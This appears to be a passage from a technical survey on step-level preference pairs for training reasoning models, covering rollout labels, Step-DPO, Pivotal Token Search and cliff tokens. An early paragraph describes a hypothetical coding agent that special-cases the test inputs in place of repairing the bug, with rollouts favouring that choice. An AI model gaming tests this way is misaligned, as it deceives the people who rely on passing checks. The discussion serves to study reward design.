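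Rollouts by a weak player can still rank moves usefully. In Tesauro and Galperin's tests, a program that chose moves at random lost an average of 0.330 points per decision, but only 0.131 when it chose them using rollouts played at random. A simple network that lost to a strong program by 0.52 points per game played it almost evenly when it chose its moves by rollouts. The player continuing the game made many mistakes, but it made them after good and bad moves alike, so the better move often still scored higher.

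The estimate also depends on the checker. Suppose a coding agent can either repair a bug or add a special case for the exact inputs in the test file, and the checker only runs those tests. If the repair leads to a pass 70% of the time and the special case 95%, rollouts will favour the special case. More rollouts would reduce the noise in that label but would not correct it. A milder version of this problem occurs in mathematics, where most checkers check only the final answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual examination of one model's correct answers, which found faulty reasoning in a substantial share of them and in a larger share on harder problems.

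### Turning success counts into labels

The use of rollouts to label reasoning steps became widely known through Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. They wanted to train a process reward model without paying people to mark every step, and defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, which they called the completer, wrote N continuations from each step. They considered two ways of turning the results into a label:

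- A *soft label* is the fraction of continuations that succeed.
- A *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

They compared these labels with their own marks on 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four continuations, the hard labels agreed with the marks 86% of the time. Agreement fell as the number of continuations increased. They attributed the drop to false positives.

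A step with success rate q gets a positive hard label with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, where N is the number of continuations. For the mistaken step in the ticket problem, where q = 0.1, this is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and almost 100% with 64. More sampling makes the soft label more precise, but it eventually gives a positive hard label to any step from which success is possible. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) shows with a similar binomial model that positive hard labels are least reliable as signs of a correct step when they rest on one or two successes.

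Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommend hard labels for training a process reward model. With eight continuations per step, their models got worse as they raised the number of successes required for a positive label. Hard labels also beat soft ones after the researchers filtered out doubtful examples. They reason that a correct step should count as correct even if the model often fails afterwards.

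That advice does not apply to choosing between siblings. With eight continuations, both steps in the ticket problem would get a positive hard label more than half the time, and the comparison would then be a tie. Their soft labels would nearly always differ by a large amount.

### Rollouts compared with other labels

Zhang and colleagues also compared process reward models trained on step labels from rollouts, from a large language model acting as judge, and from humans. They used the same 860,000 solutions for the rollout and judge labels, and took the human labels from PRM800K, an existing dataset. They tested each model on finding the first mistake in ProcessBench solutions, where the F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without mistakes. They also tested each model on picking the best of eight answers to problems from seven benchmarks.

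| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Finding the first mistake (F1) | Accuracy of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues explain that the second test counts an answer as right even if its reasoning is faulty, so a reward model is not penalized there for giving faulty reasoning a high score. The differences in the second test are small, and none of the three models beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The first test gives much clearer evidence that rollouts are a poor guide to correctness. Its comparison with human labels is less controlled than its comparison with the judge, because the human-labelled dataset contains different solutions.

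Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers with human labels from PRM800K and found that they agreed only 61 to 67% of the time. This is far below the 86% in *Math-Shepherd*, probably in part because the problems are harder. Larger completers did no better than small ones, whereas Shao and colleagues had found that larger ones gave better labels. Both findings are plausible, because a stronger completer fails less often after correct steps but also reaches the right answer more often after wrong ones.

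Combining rollouts with a judge model helps. Xie and colleagues had a judge model read each successful rollout and count it as a failure if it succeeded only by correcting the step in question. For one completer, this raised agreement with the human labels from 61% to 71%. Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions on which rollouts and the judge agreed about where the first mistake was. This left about 40% of the data, and a model trained on it found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

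Whether such corrections improve a preference pair depends on what the pair is for. If the aim is to make the model succeed more often, its ability to recover from a step is part of that step's value, and removing recoveries makes the estimate less accurate. If the aim is sound reasoning, judging whether the step is correct is a better measure, and training on scores from ordinary rollouts may teach the model to write errors that it can repair later.

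A learned scorer can evaluate each new step without fresh rollouts. *StepWiser* (2025), for example, is a judge model that reasons in words before giving its verdict on a step. According to Liu and colleagues, its training labels come from rollouts and reflect the relative change in success rate over each stretch of reasoning. Such a scorer can reproduce errors in its labels and make new ones on unfamiliar text.

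Kazemnejad and colleagues ran a test that is more relevant to branched pairs. They sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and used 256 rollouts per step to establish which was best. For most of training, PPO's value network picked the best step little more often than chance, while their rollout estimates picked it reliably. The network's errors also grew later in the solution, perhaps because late prefixes are more varied and less like its training data. Rollouts became more accurate there because less of the outcome was undecided. The network learned during reinforcement learning, so a scorer trained on many rollouts per step might do better.

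In a few settings a program can compute the value of an action exactly. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (Labarta, Pahde and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repair faults in a small simulated computer network. A model of the network counts the repairs still needed, d, before and after each action. The advantage of an action is d(before) − d(after) − 1. A successful repair scores 0, an action with no effect on the count scores −1, and an action that breaks something scores −2 or less. These scores require no sampling and do not depend on the agent's skill, unlike rollouts, which give little information about the actions of a weak agent that nearly always fails.

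But the exact score measures progress for a perfect player, who already knows where the faults are. About half of the agents' actions only inspected the network, and each scored −1, the same as a useless command. An agent that has to find the faults first may well need those inspections, and rollouts by the same agent could give credit for them.

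## Replacing the first wrong step

One way to build a branched pair is to find the step where a failed answer went wrong and have the model write that step again. This takes less compute than scoring every step with rollouts. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure that many later methods reuse. Two months earlier, *Self-Explore* (2024) had already applied DPO to single steps, targeting the "pit" where a solution goes wrong.

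### From a failed answer to a preference pair

Wrong answers to mathematics problems often begin correctly. DPO on whole answers penalises the correct opening along with the mistake, which Lai and colleagues regard as a serious source of noise. Their procedure has three stages:

1. **Collect errors.** The model solves problems with known answers, using a prompt that makes it number its steps. The researchers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
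2. **Locate the mistake.** A person or GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, reads each solution from the top and records the number k of the first wrong step.
3. **Replace it.** The original model continues several times from the k − 1 correct steps. The researchers keep the continuations that reach the known answer and take the first step of one of them as the preferred step.

The judge only has to find the mistake, not write a correction. Some continuations reach the right answer despite a wrong step, so a person or GPT-4 may also have to check the preferred step.

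The loss is the ordinary DPO loss, with the problem and the k − 1 correct steps as the prompt x, the preferred step s⁺ as y⁺ and the wrong step s⁻ as y⁻.

A judge has marked the rejected step wrong, but the only evidence for the preferred step is one successful rollout. In the ticket problem, the model writes the correct step A three times out of four, and 96% of its successful continuations begin with A. If it wrote the mistaken step B three times out of four, only 75% of its successful continuations would begin with A. Checking the preferred step therefore matters most where the model often goes wrong, and a collection of failed answers will contain many such places.

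### A worked example

One of the published pairs comes from this problem: find the least positive integer x for which x + 4609 ≡ 2104 (mod 12), meaning that the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by 12. In three correct steps, the model rewrites this as x ≡ 2104 − 4609 = −2505. The two versions of step 4 are, in short:

- **Rejected:** Add 12 until the number is positive: −2505 + 12 · 210 = 30.
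- **Preferred:** Divide −2505 by 12, which leaves a remainder of −9, then add 12 to get 3.

The rejected solution goes on to reduce 30 to 6, but the right answer is 3. Its only mistake was in the arithmetic. Since 12 · 210 = 2520, the sum should have been 15, and subtracting another 12 gives 3.

The two steps in the pair differ in more than that mistake. The preferred step also uses division instead of adding multiples of 12, and it takes six short sentences instead of two. The loss rewards all of these differences together. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the same problem with whole solutions. If a well-executed bad strategy beats a badly executed good one, it is unclear whether the model should change its strategy or its execution. They first train on comparisons between strategies, then mostly on pairs that match a flawed solution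 with a repaired version using the same strategy.

In the congruence example, learning to prefer division might still help. Both methods are valid, but division has a higher value for this model if the model often makes mistakes when adding large multiples. One success and one failure are not enough to establish that division has a higher value.

### Results and comparisons from 2024

Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 pairs and used them to train several models that they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. The table gives accuracy on MATH for two of these models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. It also includes a smaller experiment that compared ordinary DPO with Step-DPO on 5,000 pairs each.

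| Model | Before | DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.1% | 64.7% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the full dataset added 0.3 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger one. The absolute scores are dated, but the comparison with DPO still matters. On MATH, Step-DPO beat DPO by 0.8 and 1.6 points, or about 40 and 80 of the 5,000 test problems. This advantage cannot be credited to the shared prefix alone, because Step-DPO also cuts the outputs to one step and uses a judge to locate the mistake.

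A second experiment compared preferred steps from the model itself with corrections written by GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 55.8% with its own steps and 55.1% with GPT-4's. Lai and colleagues explain that the model gives text from another source a very low probability, which DPO then struggles to raise. Style may also have contributed, since a model can learn to tell GPT-4's writing from its own without learning any mathematics. *Self-Explore* gives a similar explanation for a result of its own, in which two versions of a model had written the preferred and rejected texts and the model in training soon ranked nearly every pair correctly. It also suggests that the model saw a limited number of questions, which may have led to overfitting.

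### Starting from a correct solution

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, avoid needing a judge by working in the opposite direction. They take a solution that reached the right answer, choose one of its steps at random, and have the model continue from there until it produces a wrong answer. The original solution is the preferred output and the new one is rejected. The loss covers everything after the branch point.

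A model that can solve a problem may not fail often, so Lu and colleagues raised the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, to get more errors. Keeping the temperature high throughout produced garbled text, so they started at 1.1 and added 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4.

This guarantees only that the mistake comes after the branch point. The rejected solution may contain several correct steps before it goes wrong, and the loss penalizes those too. Temperature is also a confound, because the model wrote the preferred solutions at a temperature of 1. The rejected ones probably contain more unlikely words, so the model could reduce the loss by avoiding such words without learning any mathematics.

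The method also assumes that a solution with a correct answer contains no wrong steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 such solutions and found mistakes in only 2 of their 369 steps. This low error rate may not hold for harder material. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), where physicists annotated the solutions, 24 of 154 solutions with correct answers contained a reasoning error.

Lu and colleagues trained on a mixture of their branched pairs and ordinary whole-answer pairs, and compared this with DPO on about the same total number of pairs, roughly 30,000. On three 7-billion-parameter models, the mixture scored 0.3, 2.0 and 2.2 points higher on MATH and 0.3 to 2.1 points higher on GSM8K. The advantage was consistent but small, and some of it may come from the temperature difference.

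Step-DPO trains only on prefixes of failed answers, while the branched pairs in Step-Controlled DPO start only from prefixes of successful answers.

### Whether a first error exists

Step-DPO assumes that a failed solution has a first wrong step and that everything before it is right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* defines the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the relevant science or the solution's own earlier reasoning. In a pilot study with 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time, and came within one step of each other 64% of the time. They disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning, where a model may try an idea without committing to it. Eighteen solutions are too few for precise figures, but annotators agreed much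 more often on whether there was an error than on where it was.

Published benchmarks leave out much of this disagreement. *ProcessBench* (2024) used annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and discarded a solution if five of them could not settle on an answer. Harder problems generally needed more annotators. *LSR-Ben* (2026) had three people mark each solution and kept only annotations with a majority. A judge's accuracy on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on solutions whose first error is disputed.

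Finding the first wrong step may also be harder for models than correcting it, as the title of *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) indicates. Giving the judge the correct answer helps somewhat. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), for example, gives OpenAI's o1 model the problem, the correct answer and the failed solution, and prompts it for the number of the first wrong step.

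Suppose the judge picks the wrong step in the congruence problem. If it picks step 3, the correct subtraction that gives −2505, the rejected step is correct and the replacement is probably another correct version of it, so the model learns little from the pair beyond a preference for different wording. If it picks step 5, which restates the result as x ≡ 30, the prefix already contains the mistake, and the model can reach the right answer only by correcting it or by luck. Training also discourages a valid inference, because the rejected step follows correctly from the line before it.

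The first error in a solution may not be the cause of its failure, even when it is correctly located. If a solution to the ticket problem began by calling four an odd number and later misread the voucher, the remark about four would be the first false claim, but replacing it would hardly change the chance of success. Sampling rollouts from both the rejected step and its replacement would reveal this, but Step-DPO was meant to avoid that extra sampling. Liu and colleagues describe CausalFlow, a method that tests causes more directly by changing steps in a failed attempt to identify those that led to the failure. It then pairs these steps with validated corrections.

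Replacing the first wrong step is least suited to models that check their own work, because a mistake that the model later repairs does no lasting harm. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore presents a way to label their reasoning beyond the first mistake. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one, and they score the whole chain of reasoning instead.

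### Refreshing the pairs during training

A fixed set of pairs reflects the mistakes of the model that generated it. As training changes the model, some of those mistakes may become rare and others more common. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) therefore builds new pairs from the current model in each of four rounds, using about 3,000 problems per round.

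They also stop looking for a first error. In each solution they pick four steps at random, sample alternatives and compare success rates estimated from eight rollouts. A pair enters the training data if

log Q̂(s⁺) − log Q̂(s⁻) > 0.4,

which requires the better step to succeed about 1.5 times as often as the other. (Their estimator also adjusts the rollouts with a learned value model.) Applied to plain success counts, this rule is lenient where success is rare. It accepts one success against none but rejects eight against six. Two equally good steps that each succeed 10% of the time would split one to none in about a third of comparisons.

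Even so, the step pairs worked better than whole-answer pairs. Across four benchmarks in mathematics, science and logic, average accuracy was 5.8 to 7.5 points higher with Step-DPO than with DPO, depending on the model. Step-DPO's average was within a point of GRPO's, which learns from the outcomes of whole attempts. All the methods used the same problems, but labelling step pairs took at least 64 rollouts per problem, while DPO used four complete answers. GRPO had a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, half the limit for the other two. Xiong and colleagues refreshed the pairs for DPO as well, so the comparison does not show how much refreshing helped.

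### Learning to correct a mistake

Step-DPO teaches a model how to avoid a wrong step but not how to recover from one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) adds a second stage that moves the branch point to just after the mistake, so the prefix includes the wrong step. The preferred continuation points out the error and gives the correct step, while the rejected one continues as the original failed solution did. The researchers built 8,416 such pairs from the dataset that Lai and colleagues released.

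Their first stage is Step-DPO itself, which they reran on seven models. It raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points on MATH and 0.3 on GSM8K. A fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B, which Lai and colleagues had also used, gained 0.1 points on MATH, compared with 1.2 in the original experiments. The new runs made three passes through the data instead of eight. Four of the models were also newer than the dataset, so they trained on pairs written by other models.

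Adding the second stage brought the average gains to 1.1 points on MATH and 0.7 on GSM8K. An experiment with Qwen2-7B-SFT separates the two stages:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 87.6% |
| Step pairs only | 55.3% | 87.6% |
| Correction pairs only | 53.1% | 87.3% |
| Both at once | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Step pairs, then correction pairs | 55.6% | 87.9% |

Training on correction pairs alone made the model slightly worse, and most of the improvement on MATH came from the step pairs. After both stages, a Llama model flagged only 33% of its wrong steps but solved more problems than an earlier self-correction method that flagged 55%.

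### Learning when to stop

The siblings in a pair can also differ in whether the model keeps reasoning. In *SKIP* (2026), Lin, Zhang and colleagues insert the words "The answer is" after each sentence of a solution and record the model's answer. If the answer is wrong after an early sentence and right after a later one, they prefer the longer version. If it is right at both points, they prefer the shorter version, provided the answer was wrong at some still earlier point.

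In one of their examples, the model has to work out the change from 100 dollars after someone buys three calculators for 8, 16 and 48 dollars. Once the solution has listed the prices, the model correctly answers 28. After the next sentence, which adds the prices up to 72, it answers 72. After the subtraction it answers 28 again. Lin and colleagues pair the wrong answer with the earlier correct one to teach stopping, and with the later correct one to teach continuing. But the model had all the information it needed at each point. It probably answered 72 because "The answer is" came straight after a sum, so the label may reflect the wording of the test instead of the state of the reasoning.

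When Lin and colleagues dropped the condition about an earlier wrong answer, one Llama model's solutions to MATH problems became 4% shorter, but its accuracy fell from 47.8% to 43.7%. They suggest that training on easy questions, which the model can answer at once, led it to reason less thoroughly.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the more concise of two versions of the full method scored 46.7% on MATH with 368 tokens per answer. Fine-tuning alone on the model's own concise solutions scored 45.1% with 374 tokens. The original model used 480 tokens, so most of the shortening came from the fine-tuning. The effect was much larger for Qwen3-14B, where one version raised accuracy from 76.2% to 84.4% and reduced the length from 513 to 359 tokens.

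Lin and colleagues also attribute gains of 0.1 to 0.9 points to masking the shared prefix. Those gains are probably variation between runs, because the shared tokens cancel in their DPO loss even without masking.

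## Preference pairs that differ in one token

Replacing a whole step still changes many words, as in the congruence problem. In the smallest possible branched pair, each branch is a single token.

The DPO loss becomes very simple in this case. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. That sum is the same for both siblings, so it cancels:

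log πθ(y⁺ | s) − log πθ(y⁻ | s) = z(y⁺) − z(y⁻).

Each update raises the preferred token's score and lowers the rejected token's score by the same amount. If we ignore side effects from shared weights, the other tokens' scores don't change, so the preferred token must become more likely. DPO on longer outputs doesn't guarantee this. Fodeh and colleagues point out that it optimizes only the margin between two whole outputs, so the probability of an individual preferred token can fall.

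### How much one token can matter

Suppose a model picks token a with probability π after prefix s, and let Q(other) be its average success rate when it picks something else. Then V(s) = π Q(s, a) + (1 − π) Q(other), and the advantage of the token is

Q(s, a) − V(s) = (1 − π) × [Q(s, a) − Q(other)].

A token that the model picks 99% of the time can change the success rate by at most one percentage point, however bad it is. A token can change the rate by a large amount only if the model had a substantial chance of picking a different one.

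Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, which describes a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. They took a solution by OpenAI's GPT-4o to a problem about the roots of a polynomial and sampled 529 continuations after each token. The word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, raised the success rate from 42% to 93%. By the formula above, the alternatives succeeded only about 19% of the time. A little later, an opening bracket followed by the letter a, with a probability of 0.12, lowered the rate from 95% to 71%. Abdin and colleagues call such tokens *pivotal*.

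The solution reached the right answer, so ordinary DPO could use it as a preferred output. Training would then reward the harmful bracket along with the helpful word, and the reward for the bracket would be strong because the bracket was improbable. Many other improbable tokens in the solution didn't affect the outcome, so their contribution to the update would be noise.

### Pivotal Token Search

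Sampling hundreds of continuations after every token is expensive. The Phi-4 researchers reduce the cost with a search that repeatedly divides the answer:

1. Take the whole answer as the segment. Estimate the success rate before and after it with rollouts.
2. Stop if the two rates differ by less than a threshold, or if the segment is a single token.
3. Otherwise, split the segment where the cumulative log probability of its tokens reaches half the total, and repeat the procedure on each part.
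4. Keep every single token that changes the success rate by at least the threshold.

If one token in a 256-token answer causes the entire change and each split halves the segment, the search finds it after eight splits. Each split requires one new estimate, whereas checking every token would require 256 estimates. Splitting by log probability also makes sense because tokens to which the model gave a probability near 1 add almost nothing to the total and cannot be pivotal.

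To make a training pair, the researchers use the text before a pivotal token as the prompt. They accept a token that raises the success rate and reject one that lowers it, drawing both from continuations they have already sampled. (They use only questions that the model answers correctly 20 to 80% of the time.)

The search can miss pivotal tokens when a rise and a fall in the success rate cancel. Suppose the model in the ticket problem starts the mistaken step B, which lowers the success rate from 0.70 to 0.10, and then corrects the mistake, which raises the rate to 0.75. A segment containing both events shows a change of only 0.05, so the search stops there and finds neither. In the polynomial example, the rate goes from 0.42 before "negative" to 0.71 after the bracket, a change of 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, the search would miss a rise of 0.51 within a segment with those endpoints.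 Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search finds every pivotal token only if the success rate moves in nearly one direction throughout. That condition is least likely to hold for models that often correct themselves.

### Two valid ways to continue

One of the published pairs comes from a problem that asks when the equation 1/(2x) = (r − x)/7 has exactly one real solution. The prefix ends with "First, clear the fractions by". The accepted continuation begins with "cross-multiplying" and the rejected one with "multiplying both sides by". The pair contains only the first token of each phrase.

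Both methods are valid and lead to 7 = 2x(r − x), but the model reaches the right answer more often after choosing cross-multiplication. A judge looking for the first wrong step would find none. According to Abdin and colleagues, pivotal tokens are often choices like this, not mistakes.

The pair teaches the model to start with the method it handles better, but not how to carry out either method.

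### What the training stages added to Phi-4

Phi-4 first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate selected answers. Abdin and colleagues then applied DPO twice, first on about 250,000 examples, nearly all from Pivotal Token Search, and then on about 850,000 whole-answer pairs labelled by GPT-4o. They also trained a version without the first DPO stage.

| Test | SFT | Pivotal-token DPO | Judge-guided DPO only | Both |
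|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

The pivotal stage produces nearly all of the improvement on MATH. On GPQA and ArenaHard, each stage helps, and the two together help more. Judge-guided training has an advantage on ArenaHard, where a GPT-4 model also does the grading. The 9.8-point gain from pivotal pairs there is more surprising, because those pairs came mainly from multiple-choice questions, mathematics and code. The judge-guided stage lowered the DROP score considerably, although Abdin and colleagues doubt that the automatic scoring reflects the model's real ability.

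These results do not isolate the effect of one-token pairs, because the two stages use different data. The pivotal stage uses questions with checkable answers, and more than half of its examples are multiple-choice, which is GPQA's format. The judge-guided stage uses other prompts, includes answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and labels answers partly on style and detail. A fair test would train on whole-answer pairs from the same questions as the pivotal pairs, labelled by the same checks, but the report includes no such run. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* describes training the follow-up model with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations from OpenAI's o3-mini, with a short phase of outcome-based reinforcement learning for one variant.

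### Tokens after which nothing succeeds

In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) focus on failed answers. They sample 64 rollouts after each token and define the *critical token* as the first one after which no rollout succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% at every later token. In one example, the critical token is "owed", and the model does much better if it writes "paid" instead.

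The researchers found a critical token in all 100 failed MATH solutions they examined and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K. It differed from the token that human annotators marked as the error in 87 of the MATH solutions and 65 of the GSM8K solutions. In MATH, it came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times. When the researchers forbade the critical token and let the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and over 90% of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts.

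This definition picks out the token at the end of a decline in success rate, which may have started much earlier. If one token lowers the rate from 0.8 to 0.1 and a later one lowers it to zero, only the later one counts as critical. Zero successes in 64 rollouts also doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero, since a rate of 3% produces that result about 14% of the time.

Rollouts at every token cost about 580,000 generated tokens per GSM8K solution. For training, the researchers therefore use an approximation called *contrastive estimation*. They fine-tune one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, then compute a score for each token of a failed answer:

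s = P₊² / (P₋ × Z).

P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the two copies give the token, and Z makes the scores of all possible tokens sum to one. This formula uses the paper's setting. Suppose the only possible tokens are "owed" and "paid". The copy trained on correct solutions gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other copy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The scores are then 0.04 for "owed" and 0.96 for "paid".

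A low score is meant to indicate a harmful token. But a rare, harmless word also gets a low score if both copies assign it a low probability, so the method may flag unusual wording as bad reasoning. The researchers estimate that the method uses 0.002% as much compute as rollouts on GSM8K. That estimate treats processing a whole solution as equal to generating one token and leaves out the sampling of the training solutions, so the real saving is smaller, though still large.

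The training method cDPO applies these scores to pairs of whole answers. It multiplies each token's term in the DPO loss for the rejected answer by 1 − s, so the suspected tokens count most. It does not change the weights for the preferred answer. The two answers need not share any text after the prompt, so cDPO does not compare siblings, and it has the same confounds as other whole-answer comparisons.

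Averaged over three models, cDPO reached 77.2% on GSM8K and 33.4% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. DPO from the same starting point reached 70.5% and 29.4%. RPO, a variant that adds a term for imitating the preferred answer, reached 75.4% and 32.3%, so a much simpler change gave most of the same gain over DPO. The researchers also gave cDPO twice the learning rate of the other methods to compensate for its reduced weights, but this strengthened the push towards the preferred answer, whose weights were not reduced.

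### Sudden drops in the success rate

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, look for the drop itself, even if some chance of success remains. They sampled one answer to each of 230 mathematics problems from seven small models and estimated the success rate after each token with 64 rollouts. This took 4,047 GPU-hours, or about two and a half per answer. A token is a *cliff* if

p̂(before) − p̂(after) > 0.1 + 1.645 × SE,

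where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates, and 1.645 is the usual cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The drop must be at least 0.18 to 0.24, depending on the two rates. In one example, a model factorising 1,092 writes a second 7 where it needs a 3, and most continuations then fail.

Ko and colleagues next took failed answers and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. The new samples matter because the original estimates were already used to select the token. For Llama-3.1-8B, 60% of continuations from before the cliff succeeded on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, compared with 23% from after it. On MATH500, the rates were 54% and 27%. The evidence is weaker for other models. For Qwen3-4B on GSM1K, the rates were 38% and 36%, from only four answers.

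Of the 358 answers that contained a cliff, 116 still ended correctly. In one of these, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one cliff and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. Neither cliff was the arithmetic error.

The researchers divide cliffs into three types:

- A *deterministic* cliff is the model's top choice, with a probability above 99%.
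- An *uncertain* cliff is also the top choice, but other tokens have a realistic chance.
- A *sampled-off* cliff is a less likely token that the model happened to draw.

About 48% of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B's answers were deterministic, compared with 22% for Llama-3.1-8B, where more than half were sampled-off.

Deterministic cliffs conflict with the formula for a token's advantage. If the model picks a token more than 99% of the time, the true success rates before and after it differ by less than 0.01, but a cliff requires an estimated drop of at least 0.18. These cases are almost certainly noise in the rollouts, which inevitably produces some false cliffs in a scan of so many tokens. Ko and colleagues interpret them as a bias shared by models of the same family, because the smaller Qwen3-0.6B picks the same token at 44 of the 46 deterministic cliffs from Qwen3-8B. But two models would also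 agree on ordinary predictable text. Sampling new continuations separately for each type would show whether the deterministic cliffs are noise.

The same noise complicates a test of searches that estimate success rates less often. Ko and colleagues found 41% of the cliffs when they compared success rates every four tokens, and 35% when they compared them every 32. They attribute the missed cliffs partly to recoveries within an interval, the same cancellation that affects Pivotal Token Search. However, a false drop also tends to disappear at the next estimate, so the test does not show how often real drops cancel.

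### Training on each type of cliff

For Cliff-DPO, the researchers found cliffs in answers to the GSM8K training problems. At the position of each cliff, they took the ten most likely tokens and sampled 64 rollouts after each one. They paired every candidate that did not cause a cliff with the original cliff token. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500, in that order.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
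|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 / 48.1 | 39.3 / 25.4 | 61.5 / 51.6 |
| DPO on whole answers | 83.2 / 47.6 | 40.8 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 52.6 |
| cDPO | 84.7 / 49.1 | 45.1 / 26.3 | 66.4 / 54.0 |
| Deterministic cliffs | 82.1 / 48.5 | 41.5 / 26.6 | 63.7 / 51.9 |
| Uncertain cliffs | 84.6 / 50.8 | 44.5 / 27.9 | 66.8 / 53.7 |
| Sampled-off cliffs | 83.1 / 49.1 | 45.6 / 29.6 | 66.8 / 54.9 |

Training on uncertain or sampled-off cliffs generally beat ordinary DPO, even though it applied the loss to far fewer tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss covered about 21,000 tokens with uncertain cliffs and nearly two million with DPO. However, finding the cliff tokens took many more rollouts than building the DPO pairs. cDPO remained competitive and beat every Cliff-DPO variant on GSM1K for both Llama models.

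Deterministic cliffs helped least, which Ko and colleagues attribute to the model's near-certainty. A change in scores that lowers one token's probability from 60% to 38% might lower another's only from 99.9% to 99.7%. But the deterministic sets were also the smallest, and the differences shrank when the researchers cut the other sets to the same size. Models trained on the other two types then scored between 1.3 points lower and 0.9 points higher on GSM8K than models trained on deterministic cliffs, and 0.2 to 1.8 points higher on MATH500.

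If deterministic cliffs are mostly noise, that training run is a rough placebo. It still raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on GSM8K by 2.2 points, so some of the benefit of Cliff-DPO may not come from finding the token where an answer went wrong.

### Whether the lesson carries beyond its prefix

A one-token pair has a specific prefix, such as half a solution to one particular problem, that will probably never come up again. Training on the pair is useful only if the resulting change in the model carries over to other prefixes.

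The sampled-off results are good evidence that it does. In the GSM8K and MATH500 tests, the models always generated their most likely token. A sampled-off cliff token is by definition not the most likely one, so the untrained model would not have generated it from that prefix in these tests. Training against such tokens can therefore improve the scores only by changing what the model generates elsewhere.

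Measurements on new problems support this. Ko and colleagues recorded the probability of cliff tokens in answers to GSM1K, MATH500 and AIME problems before and after training. For Llama-3.2-1B, training on sampled-off cliffs lowered the average probability of sampled-off cliff tokens by 2.7 percentage points and that of uncertain cliff tokens by 6.6 points. Uncertain cliff tokens are the ones the model ranks most probable, so the training did more than raise the probability of tokens that already ranked first. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same kind of training lowered the probability of sampled-off cliff tokens by only 0.09 points.

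The transfer seems to have limits. All the training pairs came from grade-school problems, and neither Llama model improved on the much harder AIME problems. Qwen3-0.6B scored 2.0% on AIME before training and between 1.3% and 4.7% afterward, depending on the types of cliff in the training data.

Pairs made from one model's answers may also work poorly for another model. When Ko and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the text before 52 uncertain cliffs from Qwen3-0.6B, the cliff token was no longer the top choice in 24 cases. In those cases the larger model would usually have written a different token, so it would have less to gain from training against the cliff token.

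## Preference pairs from search trees

The searches for pivotal and cliff tokens need dozens or hundreds of rollouts for each prefix measured. Each of those rollouts provides evidence about only one prefix, whereas a finished answer in a search tree provides evidence about every step that led to it.

Suppose a model writes three versions of the first line of a solution, then three continuations of each, and so on for four lines. The tree contains 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 steps and ends in 81 complete answers. It has 40 branch points, each with three siblings that form three pairs, so it yields 120 branched pairs. Scoring each step with eight separate rollouts would take 960 rollouts, but here a program only has to check the 81 answers and average the results below each step. The amount of evidence per step is uneven, ranging from 27 answers for each first line to one for each last line. The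 27 answers also provide less information than 27 independent rollouts would, because they share only three second lines.

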